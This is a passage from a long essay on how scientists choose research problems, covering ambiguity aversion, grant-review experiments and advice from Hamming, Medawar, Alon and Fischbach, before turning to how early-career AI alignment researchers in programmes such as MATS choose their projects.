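Taken literally, however, the worst-case rule excludes even this pilot. In the worst case, the researcher loses 0.2 points finding out that A was the better choice, and ends up with 3.8 points instead of 4. This is a good reason not to treat the rule as advice. Someone who gives equal weight to the average and the worst case would run the pilot even if it meant giving up as much as 0.67 points. A researcher who looked only at averages would give up no more than 0.33, because she was willing to try B anyway. Moderate ambiguity aversion can therefore make a researcher more willing to investigate a new method, provided she gives up little to do so. In Manso's model, a worker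 who tries a new method and drops it if it fails is running a kind of pilot, although it takes her a whole period of work.

### Unknown odds in research

Franzoni and Stephan argue that some research has odds of success that even experts can't estimate. This is different from having a low chance of success, since a project with unknown odds may turn out to be easy. They don't think such projects are the norm. Many methods are routine, such as disabling a gene in a mouse, and physicists could use theory to estimate their chance of detecting the Higgs boson. Unknown odds are more common in new fields, in the earliest stages of a project and in places nobody has studied, such as parts of the deep sea.

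Scientists also have less information about the odds than investors do. An investor can use a share's past prices to estimate how much its value is likely to vary, but scientists lack comparable data because they leave many failed experiments unpublished. A chemist may find ten papers in which a method worked but no record of the attempts in which it didn't, so she can't calculate its success rate. This makes it hard for scientists to choose between projects, just as it made it hard for Foster and colleagues to say whether risky projects are worthwhile.

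Risk from unknown odds is also harder to reduce by running several projects. If an institute runs ten independent projects, each with a 50% chance of success, it can expect about five to work. If all ten instead rely on the same untested method, which may succeed either 20% or 80% of the time, the institute can expect either about two successes or about eight. Adding more projects that use the same method won't protect the institute if the method is poor.

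Franzoni and Stephan note that more knowledge can often resolve the uncertainty, and they propose paying for that knowledge separately. If a project would clearly be valuable but nobody knows whether it will work, a funder can pay for a first stage and continue only if the team reaches a milestone. If a project will certainly find something but nobody knows how valuable it will be, as with some archaeological digs, a small grant can pay for a preview. If both the outcome and its value are unknown, Franzoni and Stephan suggest giving universities general funds, because reviewers would have almost nothing to assess. They present these proposals as untested.

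IceCube, the neutrino detector at the South Pole, began with a similar pilot. In 1988, the US National Science Foundation gave Halzen's team $50,000 to study the optical quality of the ice, through a programme that didn't require outside review. The main project received its first funding in 2000 and was finished in 2010. A real pilot provides less information than the imaginary one above. Even after this early study, the team placed an instrument in ice that was too shallow.

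Funders often expect applicants to resolve the uncertainty before they apply. When the NIH funded a large programme to determine protein structures, applicants had little chance unless they could show they already had the necessary crystal. Scientists summed up the policy as "no crystal, no grant." A newcomer with no earlier grant to draw on may avoid a problem with unknown odds because she can't afford the pilot study, even if she is comfortable with ambiguity.

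### Familiar methods

Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, found in experiments that people who felt knowledgeable about a subject preferred betting on their own judgment to betting on a chance event they considered equally likely. They even gave up a significant amount of money to do so. People who didn't feel knowledgeable showed no such preference. For example, a football fan who gives her team a 60% chance of winning may prefer betting on the match to betting on an urn in which 60% of the balls win. Ambiguity aversion alone would make people prefer the urn, since they know its odds but don't know exactly how reliable their own judgment is.

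If scientists behave in the same way, they will favour methods they know well. A biologist who has spent ten years growing nerve cells may choose another nerve-cell project over a statistics project that she considers equally likely to succeed. This would narrow her choice of methods but wouldn't necessarily make her choose safe problems, because feeling competent might also encourage her to try something uncertain in her own field. James Allison's persistence with CTLA-4 fits this description, although one case can't show that feeling competent was the reason.

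Heath and Tversky explain their result in terms of credit and blame. An expert who bets on her own subject and wins can take credit for her knowledge. A novice who wins just looks lucky, and if she loses, people may ask why she was betting on something she didn't understand. This would give scientists a social reason to stay with familiar methods, and they may be right to worry about blame. In Azoulay and Greenblatt's study, the NIH was less likely to renew the grants of investigators who moved into topics new to them. An investigator who expects this may stay with familiar work even if she doesn't particularly dislike unknown odds.

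Moore and co-authors (2010) pointed out that most earlier tests of competence and ambiguity had also varied how much control people had and whether the uncertainty came from chance or from missing information. They separated these factors in three experiments and found strong evidence that ambiguity aversion and competence each have their own effect. In one experiment, participants preferred a bet on chance with clear odds to a bet on their own ability that also involved an unknown element of chance. The participants were not choosing research projects, but the results suggest that a scientist may be comfortable not knowing whether she is skilled enough to make an experiment work, but less comfortable not knowing whether the phenomenon exists.

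Aversion to ambiguity also depends on how options are presented. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found that people were averse to ambiguity when they evaluated a clear bet and a vague one together, but the aversion seemed to disappear when they saw only one of the bets. They proposed that it comes from comparing a vague option with a clearer one, or oneself with someone who knows more. A student might therefore accept an uncertain project if it is the only one her supervisor proposes, but reject it if it is listed beside a more predictable one. A newcomer surrounded by experts might also be more cautious than she would be alone.

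### How scientists judge other people's proposals

*Choose Your Moments*, an experiment by Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, found that biomedical researchers value disagreement among a proposal's reviewers. This is the main evidence against a general dislike of unknown odds among scientists, because odds can be unclear when experts disagree. Franzoni and Stephan give the example of an urn that one expert says is all red and another says is all black, which people like less than an urn they know to be half red and half black. If scientists felt the same way about grant proposals, we would expect them to avoid those with conflicting reviews.

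Carson and colleagues reached 6,088 biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants, and 563 (9.2%) completed one of two experiments. In the first experiment, 313 scientists ranked sets of four proposals. Each proposal had the title and summary of a real NIH grant, along with 30 invented review scores and their average and spread.

The scientists mostly followed the average score. Raising it by one standard deviation increased a proposal's chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of about 33%. Among proposals with the same average, an increase of one standard deviation in the variance of the scores raised that chance by 1.8 points. This preference for disagreement was about a tenth as strong as the preference for a high average, but ambiguity aversion would have the opposite effect.

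The scientists' preference for higher variance could still change which proposals receive money. Suppose two proposals both average 6.3 on a nine-point scale where 9 is best, but the variance of the scores is 3.3 for one and 9.5 for the other. The NIH's method would place both near the middle of the ranking. Ranking them by the scientists' preferences would move the higher-variance proposal up to the 63rd percentile and the other down to the 44th. However, the scientists did not favour proposals that split reviewers into two opposed camps.

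Scientists' preference for disagreement was stronger for proposals close to their own research and almost vanished for distant ones. This difference appeared among participants who said they always read the summaries, but not among those who said they rarely or never did. The pattern fits Heath and Tversky's finding that people are more comfortable with uncertainty on subjects they know. Specialists may also be better at telling whether a critical reviewer has missed the point.

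In the second experiment, 250 other scientists chose four proposals out of ten and then learned that the budget would cover only three. Reviewers tended to disagree more about the dropped proposal than about the three that were kept. When the scientists could instead add a fifth proposal, reviewer disagreement made no clear difference. Caution appeared only when money was short, which scarcity might explain but a fixed dislike of ambiguity would not.

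All this evidence about ambiguity is indirect. Reviewers may disagree about a proposal because some find it dull, even if they all expect it to work. The participants also saw 30 scores for every proposal, far more information than a scientist usually has about an untested idea. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that the experiment didn't measure how risky the proposals were and couldn't reproduce the high stakes of a real NIH competition. However, the scientists compared several proposals side by side, and Fox and Tversky would expect ambiguity aversion to appear in such comparisons.

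Carson and colleagues published the study as a working paper. The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, released its assessments in May 2025. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Hutchins, Zumel Dumlao and colleagues, 2025) combines them with a brief response from the study team. In *Evaluation 2 of "Choose Your Moments"*, Hutchins (2025) called it "an interesting study on review decision-making". This comment is favourable, but it is about reviewing and does not endorse any claim about how scientists choose their own problems.

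A different experiment seems to show that reviewers do penalise uncertainty. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, asked 605 experienced grant reviewers to score short summaries of invented proposals, as if a colleague had just described them. Each reviewer scored one proposal with no weaknesses and one with added risk, which was an investigator with little experience of leading research, a plan without pilot studies, or both.

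*Assessment of Grant Peer Reviewers' Tolerance for Risk in Research Proposals*, a conference abstract about the experiment, reports that the added risks raised the odds of a worse score about 15-fold for the inexperienced investigator, 22-fold for the missing pilots and 36-fold for both. These estimates are imprecise, and the plausible range for the missing pilots runs from 5.5 to 85. Gallo and Schmaling conclude that risks dominate how reviewers evaluate proposals.

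However, the risky proposals in this experiment offered no extra benefit to make up for the risk, since they described the work's importance and novelty in the same way as the version without weaknesses. Even a reviewer indifferent to risk and ambiguity should prefer the proposal more likely to deliver the same benefits. To detect an aversion, the experiment would have needed a risky proposal with a correspondingly larger benefit, or one with the same estimated chance of success but less evidence behind the estimate.

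Gallo and Schmaling also tested whether more risk-tolerant reviewers give higher scores, and found no relationship. They measured risk tolerance with a personality questionnaire on openness to experience. Somebody can enjoy new ideas and still dislike spending public money on a doubtful experiment, so the test may have missed a real difference. *Choose Your Moments* did measure risk aversion, and found it did not strongly predict how much scientists liked disagreement. Both results suggest that a reviewer's general attitude to risk does little to predict how she will judge a proposal, though the measures may be too crude to detect a link.

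Real grant decisions don't settle the matter either. In the February 2025 version of their study, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk as uncertainty about the probability that a project will succeed, which is close to ambiguity. But their measures are based on the papers a grant produced, so they can't distinguish a project with a known 20% chance of success from one whose chance nobody could estimate. The NIH's lower renewal rate for risky grants might reflect a dislike of low odds, a dislike of unknown odds, or a reluctance to renew grants for scientists who had produced less with their funding.

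### Scientists' own projects

Carson and colleagues, Gallo and Schmaling, and Azoulay and Greenblatt all studied how scientists or funders judge other people's work. None of them measured ambiguity aversion in scientists choosing their own projects, where they have more to lose.

A scientist may be less cautious about her own ideas than about other people's. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that researchers may take on risky projects because they are overconfident about their chance of success or the value of the results. An overconfident researcher may not notice that the odds are unknown, because she feels sure of them. Her colleagues could still see the project as ambiguous.

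A direct test could ask researchers to list the projects they are considering and estimate each one's chance of success, along with the range they consider plausible. Ambiguity aversion would lead them to choose projects with narrow ranges over equally valuable ones with the same best estimate but wider ranges. The test would have to compare projects that take about the same time, since untested methods often take longer to produce a paper, and a researcher on a two-year contract might avoid them for that reason alone. It could also offer some participants a free pilot study of a project they had passed over. If the unknown odds had put them off, many should change their minds once the pilot showed that the chance of success was as good as they had estimated.

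## Asking which problems are important

Career pressure and a dislike of unknown odds can both lead a scientist to turn down a risky problem after considering it. The mathematician Richard Hamming thought most scientists never considered one. He spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories, the American telephone system's research centre, and is best known for error-correcting codes, which let a computer repair mistakes in its data. In March 1986, he spoke to about 200 researchers at a related company about why so few scientists make significant contributions. His main answer in the transcript, *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986), is that most of them don't work on important problems.

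### The lunch table

Hamming used to eat with the physicists at Bell Labs, until the ones he most wanted to hear left after a Nobel Prize and promotions. He moved to a table of chemists and asked them what the important problems of their field were. After a week or so, he asked which important problems they were working on. Eventually, he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important and wouldn't lead to anything important. They didn't welcome him after that, and he had to find other people to eat with.

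In the autumn, one of the chemists, Dave McCall, stopped Hamming in the hall and said the remark had bothered him all summer. McCall had thought about what the important problems in his field were. "I haven't changed my research," he said, but he thought the exercise was well worthwhile. A couple of months later he became head of his department, and he later joined the US National Academy of Engineering. Hamming never heard anyone mention the other chemists as scientists, and he concluded that they had been unable to ask themselves which problems were important.

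This is weak evidence that asking which problems are important helps. McCall said he was still doing the same research, so his promotion can't have come from switching to a more important problem. He was probably promoted for work he had done before that summer. He may have been the ablest chemist at the table, and able people may be more willing to take an awkward question seriously. Hamming was a mathematician, so he also might not have heard if another of the chemists did well.

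Hamming also questioned himself, and more regularly. From lunchtime on Fridays, he would discuss only what he called great thoughts, such as how computers would change science. He kept this up for years and estimated that it took 10% of his time. When he noticed that he believed the important work lay in one direction but was spending all week on something else, he changed what he was doing. His case is better evidence than McCall's that the question can change someone's research, although we have only his account of it.

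### A reasonable attack

Hamming said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity. Solving any of them would guarantee a Nobel Prize, but he said they were not important problems "because we do not have an attack", meaning a way to go about solving them. He said that a problem is important because there is a reasonable attack on it, not because of its consequences. Taken literally, this would make even a trivial problem important if we knew how to approach it. He presumably meant that an important problem needs both large consequences and a reasonable attack.

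Hamming's sense of "important" is narrower than the usual one, because it leaves out problems that nobody yet knows how to approach. A scientist who asks his question is therefore selecting for tractability to some extent, but not for a low risk of failure. Hamming says that great scientists often pursue an opportunity and fail, and that a few successes are enough.

He departs from his own definition when he says that most great scientists know between 10 and 20 important problems they are still looking for a way to attack. By his definition, those problems aren't important yet. The list is useful because a scientist who keeps a problem in mind can notice when a new method makes it approachable, then drop everything else and start. His advice makes most sense as two separate habits: remembering the problems that would matter most, and working on those that have become approachable.

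### Do scientists know the important problems?

Hamming's argument has three premises. The first is that scientists know, or could easily work out, which problems in their field are important. The second is that they neglect these problems out of habit rather than by deliberate choice. The third is that working on important problems makes important results more likely.

He takes the first for granted and tells his audience that he won't define significant work because they know what he means. Some scientists do, though they may need help. The biochemist Max Perutz recalls in *True Science*, a review for the London Review of Books, that a cousin's husband told him haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells, was important. Perutz then spent 22 years working out its structure.

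Others find the question hard even with long experience. In Edge's *What Questions Are You Asking Yourself?* (1998), the evolutionary biologist George C. Williams replied that he couldn't think of a question of great intellectual or practical interest that somebody had some hope of solving. It is easy to name problems that would matter if solved, such as ageing or the origin of life, but much harder to name one that also has a reasonable attack.

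Students get little practice at choosing problems. In advice to students that appears in the University of Fribourg's *FGLS reading package*, the physicist Steven Weinberg points out that professors normally set only problems they know can be solved. A new researcher may therefore have solved hundreds of problems without ever having to judge whether one was solvable.

Experienced scientists can also disagree about what counts as a reasonable attack. Perutz writes that Fred Sanger and Dorothy Hodgkin, who both won Nobel Prizes, began studying the chemical formula and structure of insulin without a clear idea of how to find the answer. A careful colleague applying Hamming's definition might have advised them both to work on something else, but Sanger later invented methods for problems that others believed could not be solved.

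A discovery's importance can also come as a surprise. In the early 1960s, Baruch Blumberg was looking for unusual proteins in people's blood because he thought they would show how evolution works. He found one in a patient with haemophilia, and only one of the other people he tested, an Aboriginal Australian, had an immune reaction to it. After three years of work, his team discovered that the protein came from the hepatitis B virus, and hospitals could then screen donated blood for it. Blumberg said he could not have planned the investigation to find the cause of hepatitis B. If Hamming had asked him which problems in his field were important, he might have given a good answer about evolution, but it would not have included the discovery he is remembered for.

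### Habit or judgement

Several scientists share Hamming's impression that their colleagues choose problems without much thought. *Advice for translational neuroscience*, written by researchers about their own team's practice, calls the choice of projects fundamental but "rarely examined" and says whims often drive it. In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009), the biologist Uri Alon writes that scientists seldom discuss the subject openly and that a common mistake is to take the first problem that comes to mind.

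Interviews with junior scientists, however, suggest a good deal of calculation. *Unsustainable Growth, Hyper-Competition, and Worth in Life Science Research* quotes a senior postdoc who said that some interesting projects are hard to fund and publish because reviewers consider the topic out of fashion. The postdoc therefore planned from the start what would go into the paper, and said that newcomers don't expect to have to be so calculating. According to *From 'making lists' to conducting 'well-rounded' studies*, which is about soil microbiology, researchers judge whether a problem is "do-able" partly by the people, money and time they can get now. They also consider whether it will yield enough publications, soon enough, to keep them competitive.

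Scientists also weigh how crowded a field is, according to older sociological work summarised in *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle*. A scientist can more easily be first in a small niche than in a crowded field, but fewer colleagues will notice and being first is worth less. Highly complex problems attract a few eminent researchers, while ordinary researchers crowd into simpler ones. Perutz thought that in many subjects it had become hard to find an important problem that crowds of people weren't already working on. A junior scientist who knows which problems are important may therefore avoid them because she expects a larger laboratory to solve them first.

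McCall's case also counts against habit as the whole explanation. He spent a summer thinking about the question and didn't change his research, so by the autumn he was no longer continuing out of mere habit. Hamming doesn't give the reason, but McCall may have decided that his work was already important, or that nobody had a way to attack a better problem.

Asking which problems are important takes little time, and it should help people who have drifted into their topics. It will help less with a scientist who has already considered an important problem and rejected it because her contract ends in eighteen months. She needs a longer contract, and until she gets one, the question may only make her feel worse about a sensible decision.

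Someone in Hamming's audience said that established scientists needn't worry much, but that young people were concerned about taking risks in a highly competitive environment. Hamming replied that his generation had gained its courage from winning the Second World War, and that he couldn't blame younger people for lacking it. This doesn't answer the concern, because a courageous young scientist would still have to compete for a job.

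### The odds of an important result

Hamming considers it obvious that people who don't work on important problems are unlikely to do important work. Even if he is right, most people who work on important problems may fail. Suppose 100 scientists in a field work on important problems and 5 of them make major discoveries, while only 1 of the other 900 does. Those who work on important problems are then 45 times as likely to make a major discovery, but 95 of the 100 still don't make one. Someone who interviews only the six discoverers won't hear from any of those 95.

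Hamming learned mostly from successful scientists. At Los Alamos, where he ran the computers for the atomic bomb project, he watched Richard Feynman, Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe work, and he later read scientists' biographies. He admitted that he had never dared to ask people who hadn't done great work whether the struggle was worthwhile, and called those he did ask "a biased sample". He also knew less successful colleagues, and thought that many were more able than he was but had misapplied their effort. But he doesn't report how many of them had tried an important problem and failed. Foster and colleagues' comparison of prize winners' papers has the same gap.

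His definition makes this part of the argument easier to accept. If a problem counts as important only when a scientist has a reasonable way to attack it, working on it should almost by definition raise her chance of an important result. But she has to know in advance which attacks are reasonable, and the claim that scientists know the important problems was already weakest on that point.

Time matters as well. Hamming joked that one of the chief tricks is to live a long time. If each attempt at an important problem has a 10% chance of success, a scientist who can make ten attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Hamming stayed at Bell Labs for three decades, and his stories suggest that it could be patient with others. He would have fired a colleague named Clogston, but the manager John Pierce kept him on. Clogston later invented a new type of cable, followed by a steady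 stream of good ideas. Another colleague, Bill Pfann, worked on zone melting with little recognition from his department before he won the main prizes in his field.

Hamming tells these stories to illustrate confidence, but in both cases somebody kept paying a scientist whose colleagues were unimpressed. Perutz had similar protection, since the eminent physicist W. L. Bragg lent his name to secure funds during what Perutz calls the long lean years. A researcher who has to find a new job every two years could follow Hamming's advice exactly and still not get the chances Hamming's colleagues had.

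Part of the advice does suit people with little freedom. Hamming accepts that beginners may not control what they work on, but says they can often change how they approach it. He once had to solve a set of equations for a military project on an early digital computer, and his crude method was already giving the right answers. He realised the job was a chance to show that digital machines could beat the analog ones then in use, so he reworked the method into an elegant general one. The results were the same, but the method was known by his name for years. The task became more important without becoming much riskier, because he already had an answer to deliver.

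Hamming also warned against working only on large problems. After winning a Nobel Prize, the physicist Walter Brattain promised not to change, but Hamming said that within weeks Brattain could work only on great problems. Hamming thought the same thing had ended the scientific career of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. He believed that great results grow from small problems, which famous scientists stop working on.

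### The art of the soluble

The immunologist Peter Medawar had reached a similar position two decades earlier. People remember it for his description of research as "the art of the soluble", which became the title of his 1967 essay collection. In the passage that Taylor quotes in *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble*, Medawar says that good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve. He adds that this is why some of the most important problems in biology were not yet on the agenda.

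Medawar, unlike Hamming, separates whether a problem is important from whether it can be solved. He could have called time travel important but insoluble, whereas Hamming says it isn't important. Neither would advise a scientist to work on it, and a field that followed either of them would work on much the same problems as Kuhn's puzzle-solvers. But Medawar's wording has an advantage, because scientists who use it are less likely than those who use Hamming's definition to forget that the problems they pass over can matter.

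Medawar also says that nobody admires a scientist for failing at a problem beyond her competence. That is probably true, and a good reason for a newcomer to be careful. But scientists often discover the limits of their competence only by trying. Today in Science History's *Sir Peter B. Medawar Quotes on Scientist* includes his remark that he twice spent two years looking for evidence to support hypotheses that proved groundless. He must have thought those problems soluble when he began.

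### Alon's chart

Alon plots the same trade-off on a chart with two axes, feasibility and interest. Feasibility is how easy a problem is, measured for example by how long a project is expected to take with the skills and equipment available. Interest is how much the problem is expected to add to knowledge. If one problem is both more feasible and more interesting than another, the scientist can cross out the other. The remaining problems form a Pareto front, on which she can choose a more interesting problem only by accepting a less feasible one. The table shows an example with four invented projects.

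| Project | Expected time | Interest, out of 10 | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 months | 2 | Yes |
| B | 12 months | 6 | Yes |
| C | 18 months | 5 | No, because B is quicker and more interesting |
| D | 5 years | 9 | Yes |

The best choice among the remaining projects depends on the scientist's career stage. Alon would start a new doctoral student on something like A, because early success builds confidence. The student's second project would be more interesting. Postdocs have little time, so they need problems that are feasible and very interesting, such as B. The head of a new laboratory has to choose a field for at least ten years and can take on D, if it can be divided into smaller projects for students.

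Ruling out problems that are both difficult and uninteresting is useful in itself. Alon believes that many current projects fit this description, partly because scientists assume that anything hard must be good. A researcher can drop such a project without becoming any bolder. Alon's advice that postdocs choose feasible, very interesting problems is harder to follow, because everyone wants those problems and other laboratories are probably already working on them.

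The chart also leaves out risk. A project that reliably takes 12 months has the same expected time as one that is equally likely to take 4 months or 20. A postdoc with 18 months left on her contract will finish the reliable project, but has only an even chance of finishing the other.

### Planning for failure

Michael Fischbach, a bioengineer at Stanford University, pays more attention to risk. He and his mentor, the late Christopher Walsh, developed a course on choosing problems, and Fischbach published the method in the journal *Cell* in 2024. In an interview for Stanford News, *How to pick* (2024), he advises spending months on possible projects, using prompts such as how to improve an existing process. He warns against choosing a problem just because it is easy, and against joining a trend too late.

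Fischbach says that scientists often feel they need a project that is sure to succeed, but that "nothing worth doing has that profile". This goes too far, since a Cochrane review is almost certain to yield a paper and can be well worth doing. But his practical advice, which doesn't depend on the claim, is that researchers should be open about a project's risks, partly because this makes it easier to persuade others that the risks are worth taking.

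One way to do this is to examine the assumptions behind a project. Anthropic's *How to use the scientific problem selection skill with Claude* includes this step in its version of the method for an AI assistant. If a project needs three independent assumptions to be correct, and each is 80% likely, its chance of success is only 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A researcher can then start by testing the assumption that is easiest to check, and stop early if it is wrong.

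Fischbach also recommends choosing a set of possible paths instead of a single plan. Suppose a researcher's first approach to a problem has a 30% chance of working and, if it fails, she can try another with a 40% chance. Her overall chance is 58% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4), almost double that of the first approach alone, and she hasn't had to settle for a less important problem. She does need time for the second attempt, and she has to be flexible about her method. Fischbach gives the example of someone interested in both artificial intelligence and climate change, who may get stuck with a tool that doesn't suit the problem if she insists on combining them.

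### Where the advice conflicts

Medawar and Alon disagree about whose interest should guide the choice of problem. Medawar insisted that the answer has to matter to science generally or to mankind, and that it isn't enough for the problem to be interesting, a remark that inspired Chemistry World's *Why working on something that's just 'interesting' is not enough*. Alon tells scientists to ask which problem they would choose if they were the only person on Earth, because the opinions of people around them can drown out their own interests. He argues that choosing this way makes research both more rewarding and better.

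Medawar's approach protects a scientist from spending ten years on something that fascinates only her, while Alon's protects her from taking up a fashionable subject she will soon resent. Hamming wants both importance and emotional commitment, because he thinks people rarely do outstanding work on problems they aren't committed to. But he accepts more personal sacrifice than Alon, whose stated aim is to help students develop as scientists and human beings. Hamming says he had incipient ulcers for most of his time at Bell Labs and sometimes neglected his wife.

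Hamming and Alon also differ about when to think about which problems to work on. Hamming set aside part of every week for years, whereas Alon has new students and postdocs wait at least three months before they commit to a project. Three months is 5% of a five-year doctorate but 12.5% of a two-year contract. Alon says each week spent choosing can save months or years later, which would make the delay worthwhile for almost anyone. He acknowledges, however, that not everybody has the time or the freedom to choose.

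None of this advice changes what committees reward. Hamming told his audience that management could do very little to help, and he advised them to leave reforming the system to others. His advice may still help scientists who have more freedom than they use, such as a professor who got tenure years ago and has never reconsidered her topic.

### Does asking change what researchers do?

These scientists mostly offer their own experience as evidence. Hamming says that he changed direction and that McCall didn't. Alon says his principles have helped him, his students and many colleagues. Fischbach reports that his students value the slower process, partly because they have seen rushed graduate projects go wrong. People who sign up for a course on choosing problems probably already want to choose more carefully, so the course may not be the reason if they later pick bolder projects.

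A course with more applicants than places could admit students by lottery, then compare the projects chosen by those who got in and those who didn't, including any they later abandon. That would show fairly quickly whether the course changes students' choices. Finding out whether it makes major discoveries more likely would be much harder. If the course raised a student's chance of a major discovery from 1% to 5%, researchers would need nearly 300 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and they might have to wait decades to know which discoveries were major.

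## What early-career AI alignment researchers are rewarded for and choose

A newcomer to AI alignment research often spends her first months on a project that a mentor proposed, and she soon needs results to show from it. Advice on choosing important problems assumes a freedom to choose that she may not have yet. How much of that freedom she has, and how soon others judge her work, depend on how she enters the field.

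### Ways into the field

A doctoral student in alignment usually has several years before an employer judges her work. Someone on a grant for independent work may have six months, and a fellow in a training programme only ten or twelve weeks. Detailed figures exist for one fellowship, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Its applicants may differ from doctoral students and new employees at AI companies.

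MATS's autumn 2026 programme runs for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, in Berkeley and London. Each fellow works on a research project with a mentor, usually submits a research plan midway and presents the work at a symposium at the end. On another page, MATS asks fellows for a midway report on the danger their project addresses and for a "tangible research output" by the end. Fellows who show strong potential can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS accepted roughly 80% of extension applicants in recent cohorts, but in announcing the autumn programme it made the stronger claim that over 80% of all fellows receive an extension.

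Getting into MATS is much harder. For the summer 2026 cohort, 2,203 people applied and 126 (5.7%) received offers, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned MATS analysis from May 2026. For its empirical track, which covers experiments on AI systems, MATS based half of an applicant's score on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills. It also multiplied the research-skills score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was far from the projects she applied for. An applicant with 8 out of 10 on everything would score 8 if her experience matched and 6.4 if it was distant. In two earlier cohorts, reviewers also scored applicants' publication records, and the MATS (2026) analysis recommends keeping that part of the review. So a newcomer has a reason to publish something close to the mentors' interests before she applies.

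MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and that the programme has produced more than 215 publications in four years. In an earlier announcement, MATS said that about 80% of alumni worked in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. MATS compiled all these figures itself, and they don't show how many alumni would have entered the field without the programme.

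In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 alumni said the programme had helped by improving their research or technical skills, 30 by strengthening their CVs, 24 through professional connections and 21 through a mentor's reference. Answering was voluntary, so the survey probably overrepresents people who did well. Still, the answers suggest that a fellowship is valuable partly because it gives later employers evidence for judging a candidate.

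### One project in ten weeks

A researcher who needs three papers and has time for five projects can take a risk on one of them, but a fellow usually has only one project. If the success rates are the same as before, choosing a risky project over a safe one lowers her chance of having a result from 90% to 60%.

The result usually can't be a published paper, because papers take longer than ten weeks to appear. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that only 12 or 13 of the 87 fellows in one recent cohort had published anything after about six months. In an earlier cohort, which had more time, 47 of 75 had published.

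MATS extensions usually begin about two weeks after the main programme ends, so whoever decides on them presumably has to rely on preliminary results, the research plan and the mentor's opinion. This favours tractable problems more than safe ones, because a fellow can make visible progress on a tractable problem in ten weeks even if it never leads to a paper. A safe problem, such as one certain to yield a paper in two years, may give her nothing to present at the symposium.

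The extension pays $7,680 a month, so a fellow who misses a six-month extension loses about $46,000 and her mentor's help. How much a risky project reduces her chance of an extension depends on how MATS treats fellows without results, which we can't tell from the 80% acceptance rate. Suppose every fellow chose a safe project with a 90% chance of a result, and MATS accepted 85% of those with a result and 35% of those without. The overall rate would be 80% (0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35%). A fellow who instead chose a risky project with a 60% chance of a result would have a 65% chance of an extension (0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 35%). But the overall rate could also be 80% if MATS ignored results, and then a risky project wouldn't hurt her chances.

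Slow projects depend even more on this. A fellow with a six-month extension has roughly 36 weeks, enough for a project that needs 30. Suppose such a project is certain to succeed eventually but has no results at week ten. The fellow would finish it 35% of the time if MATS accepted 35% of fellows without results for the extension, compared with 80% if MATS ignored results.

Fellows who stay longer seem to publish more. In MATS's cohort labels, "8.0" seems to mean fellows who left after the main programme and "8.1" those who continued into an extension. If so, 48% of those who left and 63% of those who stayed had published, and those who stayed were also more likely to have published in the three previous cohorts. The extra time probably helped, but MATS also selected who stayed.

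MATS is well placed to tolerate failure. Mentors meet their fellows at least once a week, and research managers meet most fellows weekly, so unlike the distant colleagues in Gross and Bergstrom's model, they can tell whether someone worked hard on an idea that failed. A mentor can also explain this in a reference for funders who have never met the fellow and have little other evidence of their effort.

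Fellows who work with mentors from the AI company Anthropic can also learn more about projects before committing to one. They hear project pitches at the start and get about a week to try projects out before ranking them. Like a pilot study, this week could help a researcher who dislikes unknown odds, but it is long enough to reveal only the most obvious problems.

### What newcomers work on

The summer 2026 applications give a rough idea of what people want to work on. Applicants could select more than one track, so the same person can appear in several rows.

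| Track | Applicants who selected it | Offers to those applicants | Offer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy & Strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

About 76% of all applicants selected the empirical track, as did 85% of those who received offers. The selection process increased the share of people interested in experiments, but most of the imbalance already existed among applicants. Of the 520 applicants who did not select the empirical track, 19 (3.7%) received offers. Applicants may have anticipated this, since they could guess from the list of mentors where most of the places would be.

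These counts don't show how many newcomers choose safe problems. An experiment can be risky, and theoretical work can be fairly safe if it extends a known proof to a slightly different case. In MATS's autumn programme, one group of mentors does experimental work on scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Many people in the field consider this problem central. Other mentors build cybersecurity benchmarks or study protective equipment against engineered pathogens, which is not alignment research.

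Introductory courses may push people in the same direction before they apply anywhere. In the comments on the essay *The Field of AI Alignment*, one reader complained that BlueDot, which runs popular AI safety courses, had dropped its module on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how idealised agents reason and make decisions. The reader also said that the standard course steered people towards experimental work at AI companies. The reader had written a rival course, so this isn't a neutral description.

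### Wentworth's argument

The alignment researcher John Wentworth published the essay *The Field of AI Alignment* on the forum LessWrong in December 2024. He argues that most people in the field work on easy problems and neglect the ones that could decide whether humanity survives. He calls this streetlighting, after an old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

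Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months in a programme such as MATS or on a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people can't check its answers. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the truth. He produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep supporting him. In Wentworth's view, Bob hasn't made progress on any central problem, but funders can't easily measure that.

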